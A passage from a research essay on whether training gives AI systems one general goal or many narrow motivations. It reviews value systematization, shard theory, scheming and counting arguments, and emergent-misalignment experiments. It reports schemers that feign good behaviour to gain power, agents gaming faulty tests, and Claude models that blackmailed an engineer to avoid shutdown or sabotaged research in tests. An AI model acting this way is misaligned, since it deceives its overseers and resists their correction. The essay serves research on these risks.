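An adversary doesn't need information about the proxy goal, but it must be able to vary the feature that separates the proxy from the intended goal. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL move the cheese, it produced agents that pursued the cheese, even though the original training distribution had no levels with the cheese outside the corner. Editing only the walls and the starting position couldn't have done this, because the cheese would always have stayed in the corner.

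More training tasks help select the intended goal only if some of them reward that goal and penalize the alternatives. Moving the coin away from the end in 200 of 10,000 CoinRun levels would probably be enough to make most agents pursue it. Adding another 10,000 levels with the coin at the end would improve the agents' skills but wouldn't train them to stop for a coin anywhere else.

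## Theoretical arguments for one general goal and for many narrow ones

The CoinRun agent that Langosco and colleagues studied had learned two different proxies. Some researchers expect a much more capable system to merge such proxies into a single goal, because they think a system simplifies its goals much as it simplifies its beliefs. Others expect many narrow motivations, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Neither view depends much on how many goals a network can store.

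### How narrow values could merge

*Value systematization* (Ngo, 2023) describes how an agent that starts with many values could end up with only a few, by coming to represent its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. Ngo's clearest human example is utilitarianism. A person who cares separately about honesty, fairness and kindness may come to care mainly about welfare, and value the others only when they promote it. In physics, general relativity similarly absorbed Newton's mechanics as a special case. Ngo sums up the idea as "grokking values", after grokking, the delayed switch in small networks from memorized answers to a general rule.

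He expects advanced AI systems to start with values closely tied to whatever earned reward in training. A system that valued curiosity, access to tools and stockpiling resources might come to treat all three as ways of gaining power over the world. Another that valued obedience and human morality might adopt the broader goal of doing what people would have wanted under ideal conditions. Merging narrow values into a broader one can therefore help or harm, and is hard to predict. The new value could override the narrower ones that had kept the system's behaviour acceptable.

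In Ngo's account, the pull towards simplicity competes with conservatism, the tendency to preserve existing values. Conservatism arises partly because gradient descent changes a model in small steps. People also vary in how far they simplify. Many try to make their moral views consistent, but few do the same with their taste in food. Ngo expects AI systems to simplify less than people do, partly because brains have much tighter limits on size and data. He thus agrees that limited capacity encourages merging goals, but expects a weaker effect in artificial networks.

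A preference for simplicity can also make a goal narrower, depending on what training keeps rewarding. If an agent that values acquiring resources trains for a long time in environments where money is the only resource, the goal of acquiring money earns just as much reward. If the narrower value is simpler for the network, the broader one may disappear. Ngo calls this value concretization.

A commenter on the post questioned why an agent would choose to merge its values. The commenter argued that an agent that cares about X, Y and Z, and notices that pursuing W would usually produce all three, might use W as a shortcut when time is short. But it would still care about those three, and would check that W was producing them. Ngo replied that separate values often give no clear answer when they conflict, or in borderline cases, such as whether something counts as lying. An agent that wants clear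 answers has a reason to look for a broader principle.

However, as another commenter pointed out, an agent can also settle conflicts one by one, by learning which value wins in which situation. This need not take much capacity. Fifty values form 1,225 pairs that could conflict, but a ranking of all fifty settles every pair and takes only about 214 bits to store. A fixed ranking is crude, and it doesn't help with borderline cases, which are the better reason to expect values to merge.

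### Whether goals compress as beliefs do

Ngo assumes that whatever makes an agent's concepts simpler also makes its goals simpler. The main objection is that evidence can show that a belief is false but not that a goal is. If two theories of planetary motion fit the observations equally well, the simpler one will usually predict new observations better. A simpler goal has no comparable advantage.

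Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, applies this objection to training. Gradient descent may favour simple solutions because simple patterns are common in the world, and a learner without this preference would work badly. That would explain why a network learns simple beliefs but not why it learns simple goals, because unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no "true goals" for a simple goal to match.

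This removes one reason to expect simple goals, but others remain. In experiments by Mingard and colleagues, networks with random parameters tended to compute simple functions even before they were trained on any data. If this tendency comes from the architecture, it could affect any part of a network, including the parts that represent goals as well as those that represent facts.

Ngo has also defended the assumption directly. He thinks there is no sharp line between goals and beliefs, since wanting Y as a means to X is much like believing that Y would help bring about X. New beliefs can also leave an old goal without a clear meaning. Someone who wanted to reach the edge of the earth and then learned that the earth is round might decide to visit the poles or go into space instead. Ngo expects people to choose a replacement that is simple in terms of their new beliefs.

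One critic answered with the example of an agent that chooses a number from 1 to 10 and whose goal is to pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. When it learns the concept "even", it can describe its goal in fewer bits, but it still picks the same numbers. On this view, better concepts shorten the description of almost every goal without favouring any particular one.

An agent with the list 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 behaves the same as an agent with the goal "even" as long as no number is higher than 10. If someone offers a 12, only the agent with the goal "even" has a reason to pick it. Replacing the list with the shorter description can therefore leave behaviour unchanged in familiar situations but change it in new ones.

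A more capable agent may also acquire new goals faster than it simplifies its old ones. The whole collection of goals might then take more bits to describe, even if each goal takes fewer. Another critic observed that goals seem to become more complex from a single-celled paramecium to a dog, and again from a dog to a person. Some mathematicians, for example, want to prove theorems that most people couldn't understand.

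### Habits that reward strengthens

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, which CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, summarised in *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). They think human values are made up of "shards", influences on decisions that become active in particular contexts. When a person sees a friend smile, for example, the brain's reward system strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to tell a joke. Over time, this learning produces a shard that favours friendship in the situations that activate it.

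Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) makes a similar argument about artificial agents. Rewarding an agent for picking up trash strengthens the parts of its network that recognize trash, move towards it and put it away. The agent doesn't need a concept of a clean room or of reward for this to happen.

This explains how narrow motivations begin, but not how narrow they stay. In Udell and Noosphere89's description of shard theory, which covers both biological and artificial networks, reinforcing a circuit makes it more likely to activate again on similar inputs. A shard's breadth therefore depends on which inputs the network treats as similar. A habit of picking up trash, learned in kitchens, might activate only in kitchens, or in any room with something on the floor. The experiments on task diversity suggest that the variety of rooms in training would greatly affect how broad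 the habit becomes.

Ngo accepts much of this account but doubts that the balance of power among shards would stay stable. For example, someone might value honesty for its own sake, then become a utilitarian and start lying whenever it seems useful. In shard theory's terms, a coalition of other shards would have left the honesty shard with almost no influence.

In 2022 Turner thought agents were unlikely to value reward itself above all else, because they would acquire other values before they had any concept of reward. He no longer thinks this argument works for language models, which read about reward during pretraining, so they already have the concept when reinforcement learning begins. Training could therefore strengthen a broad motivation from the start, without first building it out of many narrow ones. He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system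 that pursues reward for its own sake.

### Three motivations with the same score

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) brings these possibilities into one framework. It describes an AI system in terms of cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the system that affect its actions. A pattern is influential if removing it would change the system's behaviour substantially and in many contexts. Reinforcement learning gives more influence to patterns whose actions earn reward. One can therefore predict which patterns will survive by asking how far each pattern's actions lead to its own selection.

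Their main example is a coding agent. Its reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a separate network that judges the quality of the code. Some of the tests contain errors, so an agent can earn more by producing the wrong output that a faulty test expects. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that could all earn the maximum reward:

- **Fitness-seekers** want to be selected, or want something that leads directly to selection, such as reward.
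- **Schemers** want something that selection would help them get later. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible in the long run, for example, might do well in training so that developers deploy it and give it more power.
- **Kludges** want several things that together produce the maximum reward, such as passing correct tests, passing faulty tests and pleasing the reward model.

An agent that only wants to do what the user asked would get less reward than the other three, because it would fail the faulty tests. Those three behave the same way during training, so reward can't determine which one develops. That depends on what Mallen and Shlegeris call implicit priors, which are everything besides reward that makes some motivations more likely than others.

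A preference for simplicity may favour fitness-seekers and schemers, because one motivation covers every context and may take fewer parameters than a collection of narrow ones. Kludges may do better under a preference for speed, since an agent can follow a habit immediately but has to work out how to serve a distant goal. Much of current language models' behaviour still comes from pretraining, because they often finish reinforcement learning without finding every action that would have earned more reward.

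The three categories also don't correspond neatly to the distinction between one general goal and many narrow ones. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that a schemer could pursue different long-term goals in different contexts. Their definition of a motivation is flexible enough to describe any behaviour as a collection of narrow motivations, each aimed at one particular action. The framework is therefore a way to predict behaviour, not a claim that a network contains separate parts for beliefs and motivations.

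The model leaves out several influences. Developers test systems before deploying them and retrain those that behave badly, which would remove some reward-seekers. For instance, developers could credibly offer a high reward for a harmful action, which a reward-seeker would accept but an agent that mainly wanted to be deployed would refuse. The order of events can also matter, since an agent that training penalizes early on for one way of cheating may never try a subtler version that would have worked. One commenter objected that the model ignores reflection, which they expected to be among the main influences on the motivations of powerful systems. Ngo's account of merging values is partly about reflection, so a system could leave training with a kludge and simplify it afterwards.

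### Three reward functions or three hundred

Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to doubt that training would produce a kludge of many narrow motivations. Suppose an agent enters a new training environment where none of its narrow motivations helps, but where it can work out which actions would earn reward. Reinforcement learning will then strengthen whatever general motivation led it to take those actions. This happens again in each new environment, whereas a narrow motivation is strengthened only in the few environments where it applies.

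They also say this might not happen, because developers may use only a handful of reward functions. An agent could then earn the maximum reward with roughly one proxy for each.

A hypothetical example shows how much the number of reward functions could matter. Suppose developers train a coding agent on 300,000 attempts, divided equally among three reward functions: the number of tests the code passes, a reward model's rating of its clarity, and how fast it runs. If the agent needs 2,000 attempts with each reward function to learn a good proxy for it, it will have all three proxies after 6,000 attempts.

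The agent could instead learn a broad motivation to work out how the developers are scoring the current task and get the highest score. This is harder to learn, so suppose it takes 20,000 attempts, but attempts with any reward function count towards it. By then the agent will have been getting full reward from the three proxies for 14,000 attempts, so the broad motivation can add almost nothing, and the likely result is a kludge of the three proxies.

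With 300 reward functions, the agent would need 600,000 attempts to learn every proxy, twice the length of the training run. The broad motivation still takes 20,000 attempts, and by then each reward function has come up only about 67 times, so the agent is now likely to learn the broad motivation first. With these numbers, learning every proxy takes as long as learning the broad motivation when there are ten reward functions.

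The broad motivation competes with the narrow proxies in the same way that Gibson and colleagues found generalizing circuits compete with memorizing ones. Storage capacity hardly matters, since even a small network has room for 300 short proxies. The broad motivation wins because every attempt strengthens it, while each attempt strengthens only some of the proxies.

The outcome depends on how many separate proxies the agent needs, which can differ from the number of reward functions. If the 300 functions fall into five equal groups, and one proxy works for each group, the agent can learn all five proxies after 10,000 attempts and will probably end up with a kludge again. A million programming tasks scored by the same kind of test might likewise require only one proxy, so varied tasks can teach an agent general skills without giving it a general goal. A single reward function could also require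 many proxies if its tests have different faults for different kinds of program.

The broad motivation an agent learns may also not be the intended one. Suppose 30 of the 300 reward functions have faulty tests, and an agent that tries to do what the user asked gets half the possible reward on those and full reward on the rest. It averages 95%, while a reward-seeker gets 100%. The well-meaning agent could also reach 100% by learning a special habit for each of the 30 faulty functions. Mallen and Shlegeris consider this sort of mixture of a broad motivation and special habits possible. In this run, though, each function comes up only 1,000 times, half the number of attempts the agent needs to learn a habit. Removing the faults would help the intended motivation more than adding another 300 reward functions with the same fault rate.

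The example also assumes that the agent can tell how the developers are scoring an unfamiliar task. If it can't, it has no successful attempts through which training could reinforce the broad motivation. Less capable agents may therefore remain kludges even when trained on many different reward functions.

### How much a simpler goal saves

Some arguments for expecting schemers rely on the simplicity of their goals. An agent that wants to follow instructions honestly needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because most such goals give it a reason to do well in training and gain power later. Training could therefore produce a schemer with the simplest long-term goal.

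Carlsmith distinguishes two ways simplicity could matter. The argument from limited capacity is that a simpler goal might leave more parameters free for other purposes and so increase reward. Simplicity bias is the possibility that training favours simple solutions even when the reward is the same.

He then estimates how many parameters a simpler goal could save. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as "honesty", and has at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes at most about a million parameters on average. A schemer that didn't have to represent honesty would save about a millionth of the model's capacity.

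Even this figure is probably far too high, because a schemer has to understand honesty, reward and its developers' wishes to behave well in training. Any model of this kind therefore already contains the concepts, and the only addition required is something that makes one of them its goal. Carlsmith compares this addition to an address in a database. With 2^50 concepts, about a million billion, an address takes at most 50 bits on average. At one bit per parameter, a schemer would save at most 50 parameters out of a trillion.

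Scheming also takes extra reasoning, because a schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its real goal and keep checking whether it is time to stop. Carlsmith imagines a model that can perform 10,000 sequential steps of computation per input. If it uses ten of them to decide to behave well, that is 0.1% of the steps, a thousand times the share of parameters that a simpler goal saves on his higher estimate. He concludes that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal, though both may be too small to affect training. He adds that saving parameters could matter more early in training, when few of them do anything useful yet.

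These figures are a stronger objection to the argument from limited capacity than to the argument from simplicity bias. In the random networks that Mingard and colleagues studied, each extra bit of description roughly halved a function's probability, regardless of what share of the network it took up. If goals worked in the same way, a goal with a description 50 bits shorter would be about a million billion times as likely. But the same bias would apply to the whole network, including any circuits that the schemer needs for its extra reasoning. If those circuits added 60 bits, the schemer would need 10 bits more than an honest agent overall, and the honest agent would be about 1,000 times as likely.

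Carlsmith also considers what would happen if training strongly favoured simple goals. If "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training would often produce agents that wanted hydrogen, even if they had trained only on collecting gold coins. He finds this implausible. Such a strong preference would also undermine a common motive for scheming, which is to stop training from changing one's goal. Behaving well wouldn't protect an agent's goal if training continued to simplify it anyway.

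### Counting the possible goals

A related argument is based on the number of possible goals. It holds that far more goals would lead an agent to scheme than would lead it to do well in training honestly, so training may be more likely to produce a schemer's goal. Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and doubts that it works. Suppose there were 2^100 schemers' goals for every other goal. If each training step halved the number of possible goals, 100 extra steps could overcome the difference, and a large model may train for more than a million steps.

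He gives more weight to a "hazy" version of the argument. In this version, scheming deserves a substantial probability because many different goals would lead to it and nobody knows which goals training favours. Partly for this reason, he put the chance of scheming at about 25% for goal-directed models that understand their situation and are trained with standard methods.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject both versions and put the probability at perhaps 0.1% or less. They point out that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks never generalize. In one experiment they cite, a network was trained on 992 of the 100 million possible four-digit additions. Almost every function that fits those 992 answers gets nearly all the others wrong, yet networks do learn to add. Researchers have also deliberately produced networks that fit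 their training data but fail on new data, often with parameters close to those that ordinary training finds, so bad solutions are available even though training rarely reaches them.

Carlsmith replied with an analogy about guessing where a man called Bob ate. If a city has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and we know only that Bob ate out, it is reasonable to guess that he went to a Chinese restaurant. Learning that he chose golf over the city's many cinemas shows that such guesses can be wrong, but we learn little from it about his taste in food. Likewise, the success of neural networks at generalizing counts against scheming only if whatever makes them generalize also makes them avoid scheming. The obvious candidate is a preference for simplicity, but that returns to the original question of whether such a preference favours schemers.

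Counting goals and measuring their simplicity can be combined by giving each goal a weight that depends on its length. If each extra bit halves the weight, 1,024 goals of 30 bits each have the same total weight as one goal of 20 bits. A large number of schemers' goals therefore matters only if those goals are not much longer than the alternatives. As a commenter on Belrose and Pope's post argued, a suitably weighted count and a measure of simplicity are two forms of the same argument.

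Evidence from simple agents may not settle the question either. Another commenter pointed out that CoinRun agents learned to pursue a moved coin, even though countless stranger rules would also have fitted their training levels. But a CoinRun agent knows nothing about training and can't scheme. An agent that understood its situation could collect the coin in every training level while having a different goal, so adding more levels alone wouldn't rule out that goal.

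### The length of the goal and of everything else

All these comparisons depend on being able to measure the length of a goal's description separately from the rest of the agent. Carlsmith describes a simple model by Hubinger that adds up the complexity of an agent's world knowledge, search procedure and goal, where only the goal differs between agents. In a real network, a different goal may also require changes to other parts of the network.

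The table gives invented lengths for the coding agent. The general agent has one goal of 40 bits and a planner of 20,000 bits to work out how to pursue it. In the kludge of habits, each proxy takes 40 bits, plus 400 for recognizing when it applies and for the habits that serve it. In the kludge with a planner, the proxies share the general agent's planner, so each needs only 20 extra bits to recognize when it applies. The table leaves out knowledge of the world, which is the same for all three.

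| Agent | Goals, 3 proxies | Total | Goals, 300 proxies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One general goal | 40 bits | 20,040 | 40 bits | 20,040 |
| Kludge of habits | 120 bits | 1,320 | 12,000 bits | 132,000 |
| Kludge with a planner | 120 bits | 20,180 | 12,000 bits | 38,000 |

The general goal is always shorter than a list of proxies. But when three proxies are enough, the kludge of habits is about 15 times shorter than the general agent, because it doesn't need a planner. The general agent becomes shorter once the agent needs 46 proxies. If the tasks require a planner anyway, replacing the proxies with one general goal saves only 140 bits for three proxies and about 18,000 bits for 300. Both savings are tiny for a large model, although a strong simplicity bias could make them matter.

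A simple goal can also require more complex reasoning to pursue than a complicated one. Ngo points out that an agent with a simple value, such as maximizing welfare, might need more complex strategies to pursue it. Carlsmith notes that a schemer's extra reasoning may take up parameters as well as time. He imagines two people who stack bricks for a million years, one because he loves it and the other to earn money for paperclips. He would expect the first to stack better, because his tastes and habits all concern bricks, but he gives this analogy little weight. If an agent never does anything in training except earn reward, the circuits that connect its behaviour to a more distant goal may also gradually disappear.

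Nobody knows how to measure these lengths in a real network. No one has found a way to prove that an agent with a goal must be longer than a model that only makes predictions, and *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* calls this claim "exactly wrong" for that reason. The claim may seem obvious because an agent needs a goal and a way to pursue it as well as knowledge of the world. If someone had found a proof, developers could avoid learned optimizers by choosing the simplest model that fits the data.

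Belrose and Pope go further and doubt that a trained network would have a separate goal to measure. They expect training to produce many context-dependent habits, which people may then describe as a goal. They argue that keeping a goal separate from the machinery that pursues it is inefficient, because the machinery then has to work for goals the agent will never have, whereas specialized machinery can take advantage of the structure of one task.

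Even a component that ranks plans by an explicit objective may not determine what the whole system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planner in which a language model suggests surgical plans and a classifier picks the one least likely to lead to a lawsuit. With enough suggestions, the classifier might pick a plan in which the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. Belrose and Pope see no reason to expect it to pick a plan to blackmail the hospital's managers, because it learned only from ordinary medical plans.

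Carlsmith replied that people do have explicit goals that explain what they do. Someone who buys a ticket to New York because they want to go there represents both that goal and how the ticket serves it. He accepted that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AI systems' goals were only a convenient way to describe their behaviour. But a system that planned as people do could change its destination without relearning how to buy a ticket.

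## What trained language models show about general and narrow motivations

Because nobody can yet read a language model's goals from its parameters, researchers can instead train it on one narrow kind of behaviour and measure how far the change spreads. Teaching a model to write harmful code might also change its answers about history or medicine if its motivations are general, but should affect only its code if they are narrow. Experiments have found both results, sometimes in the same model. Few of them varied the model's capacity, so most show how training generalizes but not whether limited capacity is the cause.

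### Broad changes from insecure code

In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that training on a narrow dataset could change a model's behaviour on many unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the existing model further on a smaller dataset. The examples were requests for help with Python code, answered with code containing security flaws that the users had not requested and the answers did not mention. After this training, the model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts.

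Betley and colleagues used control datasets to narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. Another contained the same flawed code, but users requested it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither caused broad misalignment in the original tests. Of all the datasets they tried, only the insecure code and a set of number sequences with sinister associations caused it. The flawed code therefore had this effect only when it implied something bad about the assistant that wrote it.

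How often GPT-4o gave misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. The rate was about 20% on a small set of selected questions. On questions the researchers registered in advance, it was 5.7%, hardly above the 5.2% of a control model trained to comply with harmful requests. An open model with 32 billion parameters reached 4–5% on both sets. GPT-4o and the open model differ in much more than size, so comparing them doesn't test the effect of capacity.

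In a later experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a base model, which predicts text but has not been trained as an assistant. When the training text labelled the author of the insecure code "Assistant", the model gave misaligned answers 58% of the time. When the label was "User_2", the rate was 5.6%. With secure code, the rates were 2.6% for "Assistant" and 1.6% for "User_2". Capacity can't explain the tenfold difference with insecure code, because only the label changed. The model seems to have learned something about the assistant as well as about code.

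Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a way to teach the narrow behaviour without the broad change. They fine-tuned models on several datasets, including insecure code and risky financial advice. In most cases, the better a model fitted the narrow data, the more misaligned its other answers became. For one model and the financial data, they tried 29 schedules for varying the size of the training steps over time. None gave better behaviour on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. They also cite evidence that a generally misaligned solution is more efficient and more stable than one that confines the bad behaviour to the subject of the training data. Simplicity bias would favour the general solution for much the same reason.

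Zhang and colleagues used only LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, and they name full fine-tuning as a next step. Without that comparison, the results can't show whether the limited capacity of the LoRA update made the broad change more likely.

Some of the change may also come from forgetting rather than a new motivation. Zhang and colleagues built two datasets from real chemistry questions on Stack Overflow's network, one with the highest-rated answers and the other with the lowest-rated. Training on either dataset caused broad misalignment, though the low-rated answers caused more. Good chemistry answers shouldn't teach a model to be harmful, but training on them may have weakened what it had learned in earlier safety training.

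A single misalignment rate also combines different kinds of behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight behaviours separately and finds that models with similar overall rates can differ markedly in which behaviours changed. Two models that both score 10% have not necessarily acquired the same motivation, or any single motivation.

### Crossing topics and crossing formats

Bad behavior learned in training may spread more readily to new topics than to new kinds of task. A model trained on bad medical advice might tell someone who is short of money to start a pyramid scheme. The topic is new, but the task is still to advise a person in ordinary English. For a model trained on insecure code, giving bad financial advice changes both the topic and the task.

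Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* by changing the format of the training data while keeping the content. For example, they turned a question about donating blood, with its bad answer, into a request to complete a Python function that returned the same bad advice. Changing the format cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. Data written as advice generally had more effect than data written as code, perhaps because the test questions were more like requests for advice.

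The researchers could also predict which questions would draw harmful answers. Before fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity on each question and measured how far it was from the average for the training data. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The rank correlation between this distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

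That figure overstates how well distance predicts a single answer, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 questions at similar distances and reported the network layer that gave the best result. Zhang and colleagues explained 20–50% of the variation when they predicted scores for individual questions from a model's earlier internal activity. Still, both studies suggest that the harmful behaviour spreads more to some questions than to others, depending on how the model already represented them.

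Li and colleagues compared the directions in which the internal activity of misaligned models trained on different datasets differed from normal. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, the average similarity was 0.77 between the directions for medical and financial advice, but −0.04 between those for medical advice and insecure code. If every dataset produced the same general motivation, one might expect the directions to be similar across all of them.

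They then removed one of these directions at a time from a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised the rate from 4.5% to 15.3%. At least in this model, "misalignment" seems to cover two different internal changes that lead to similar-looking answers.

Another explanation of emergent misalignment is that fine-tuning makes the model play an evil character. Li and colleagues tested this by instructing unmodified models to be evil. Across four models, the correlation between harmfulness and distance from the insecure-code data averaged −0.08, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. They concluded that fine-tuning does not switch the model to a generally evil character. However, the instructed models' correlations ranged from −0.66 to +0.69, and in one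 model, Olmo, the instruction and the fine-tuning produced nearly the same correlation. The test is therefore weaker evidence against the explanation than the averages suggest.

The study's six models had between 14 and 32 billion parameters, but the researchers didn't analyse the effect of size. Superficial features of the data can have large effects even in a single model. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign a misaligned model almost immediately, but most of this effect came from a difference in answer length. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could make the same models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

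### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Developers rarely train a model on harmful examples alone. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, mixed such examples with harmless ones and found that the resulting models behaved well on the usual test questions. The misalignment came back when the researchers added a cue that resembled the harmful training data.

| Training data | Model | Cue | Misaligned without cue | With cue |
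|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4o | Format the answer as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% ordinary chat | GPT-4.1 | Format the answer as a Python string | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | Mention the sea, seafood or fishing | 0% | 1.4–8.7% on three questions |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | Say that the answer is for a class | Near 0% | 7.1% |

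The last row revises one of the original findings. The dataset of insecure code for teaching had seemed harmless because the original tests lacked the right cue. GPT-4o, however, hardly reacted to the cue, with a rate of 0.3%.

These models had enough capacity to learn the condition "only when the prompt looks like code". A model trained on insecure code alone has the same capacity but misbehaves more widely. Description length offers one explanation. Suppose the rule that restricts bad behaviour to code takes 50 bits more to describe than the rule of behaving badly everywhere. Both rules fit the insecure code equally well, so a preference for short descriptions favours the broad one. If the training data also includes ordinary chats, and the broad rule needs one extra bit to encode each of them, the narrow rule gives a shorter total description once there are more than 50 chats. The training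 data can therefore determine whether a motivation is broad or narrow, even when network size is fixed. Moving the coin in some CoinRun levels had a similar effect.

A motivation can also be narrow in one respect and broad in another. The model trained on poisonous recipes misbehaved only in contexts related to fish or the sea, but there it also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to recipes, such as how to make money in the maritime industry.

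Models sometimes learn a condition that their developers would not expect. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model is following instructions when it behaves badly. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction to be a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model later gave misaligned answers under harmless instructions such as "You are a direct, honest assistant", but the original model did not.

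In another experiment, the researchers trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, together with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Without an instruction, most of the models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, but with the training instruction they did so nearly every time. They also did so at substantial rates when told never to adopt unexpected characters, so the cue seems to have been the wording of the instruction more than its meaning.

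Further training on good examples reduces these effects but may not remove them. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code behaved well on the standard questions after further training on 10,000 ordinary chats. With the coding cue, it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the cue.

Dubiński and colleagues compare their results with a 2025 study by Anthropic, in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks through reinforcement learning and became misaligned in other ways. After further training on human feedback in chat-like situations, one version behaved well in chat but still behaved badly in agentic work, where a model uses tools to carry out a task. Both studies show that a model can learn to behave differently in different contexts, but neither treated capacity as a variable, so they don't show how a model's size affects this.

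### Teaching reasons and using dissimilar cases

Anthropic had a similar problem with its own safety training. In fictional tests, some of its Claude models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The tests gave the model a goal and tools such as email, but nearly all of its safety training had consisted of chats without tools. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) think this gap was the main cause. They suggest that where safety training gave too little guidance, the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining, including stories about dangerous AI. Consistent with this explanation, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a test had a name other than Claude.

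The researchers compared several datasets for correcting this behaviour. The misalignment rates in the table are averages over three tests in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Cases like the tests, with the right action | About 30 million | 15% |
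| Cases like the tests, with ethical reasoning as well | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same kind of data, but more of it | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

In the second row, every training example showed an AI declining to do something harmful in a situation much like the tests, but the improvement was modest. Adding an explanation of why the action was wrong helped far more. Even with explanations, training on cases like the tests did not reduce misalignment in a separate automated audit that covered other kinds of situations.

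In the advice data, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only had to discuss it. Although this was quite different from the tests, training on it worked as well as training on 28 times as much test-like data, and the resulting model had the best overall score in the audit. The production model Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows the weakness of training on cases like the tests. After Anthropic trained it this way, its blackmail rate fell to near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on those cases.

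It is less clear whether the reasons themselves made the difference. To produce the advice data, Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit its constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19% instead of about 1%, so advice on varied dilemmas was not enough by itself, and the content of the answers mattered a great deal. But the rewriting could have improved the answers in ways other than giving them better reasoning.

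Other kinds of variety helped too. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In another, researchers added tool descriptions to chat-based safety training. The tools were never useful for the task, but the model improved somewhat faster on the agentic tests. The benefit may have come from making the training contexts more varied, which would make a habit tied to plain chat harder to learn.

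Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with two classes of Claude model, Sonnet and Haiku, and have no systematic evidence about scale. Their comparisons usually changed the data but not the model, so they show that a model of the same capacity could learn either a narrow correction or a much broader one.

The effect of an example also depends on what the model has already learned. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents that discuss a Model Spec, a statement of how a model should behave, then fine-tuned them on the same examples. Models trained on documents about different specs could end up with different values. The fine-tuning examples fitted more than one general motivation, and the earlier documents influenced which one the model learned. If earlier training makes some values easier to represent, the simplest motivation for one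 model may not be the simplest for another of the same size.

Even with these methods, developers can't count on a broad change. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general assessment of Anthropic's experience, so we can't use it to separate the effect of capacity from that of the training data.

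Lindsey also explains why behaviour alone may not reveal a model's motivations. Investigations of harmful actions often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time, and newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. A model that declines to blackmail anyone might be acting from a general concern for people or from a habit specific to that kind of scene.

### Model size and random errors

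Model size is one of the main variables in *The Hot Mess of AI*, in which Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving unpredictably. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average behaviour is from the correct result, and variance measures how much its behaviour changes from one attempt to the next. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if none of its mistakes are consistent.

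Suppose two coding agents each fail an average of 10% of 100 software tests. The first always fails the same ten tests, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second fails every test in one attempt out of ten. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, its average score on each test is 0.9, so the squared bias is 0.01, the variance is 0.09, and the error-incoherence is 90%.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors were. Errors were also more incoherent in longer attempts at the same question than in shorter ones, even though accuracy was about the same. The fact that difficult tasks take longer therefore does not fully explain the pattern.

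Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. Their remaining errors were also more consistent on easy questions. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy.

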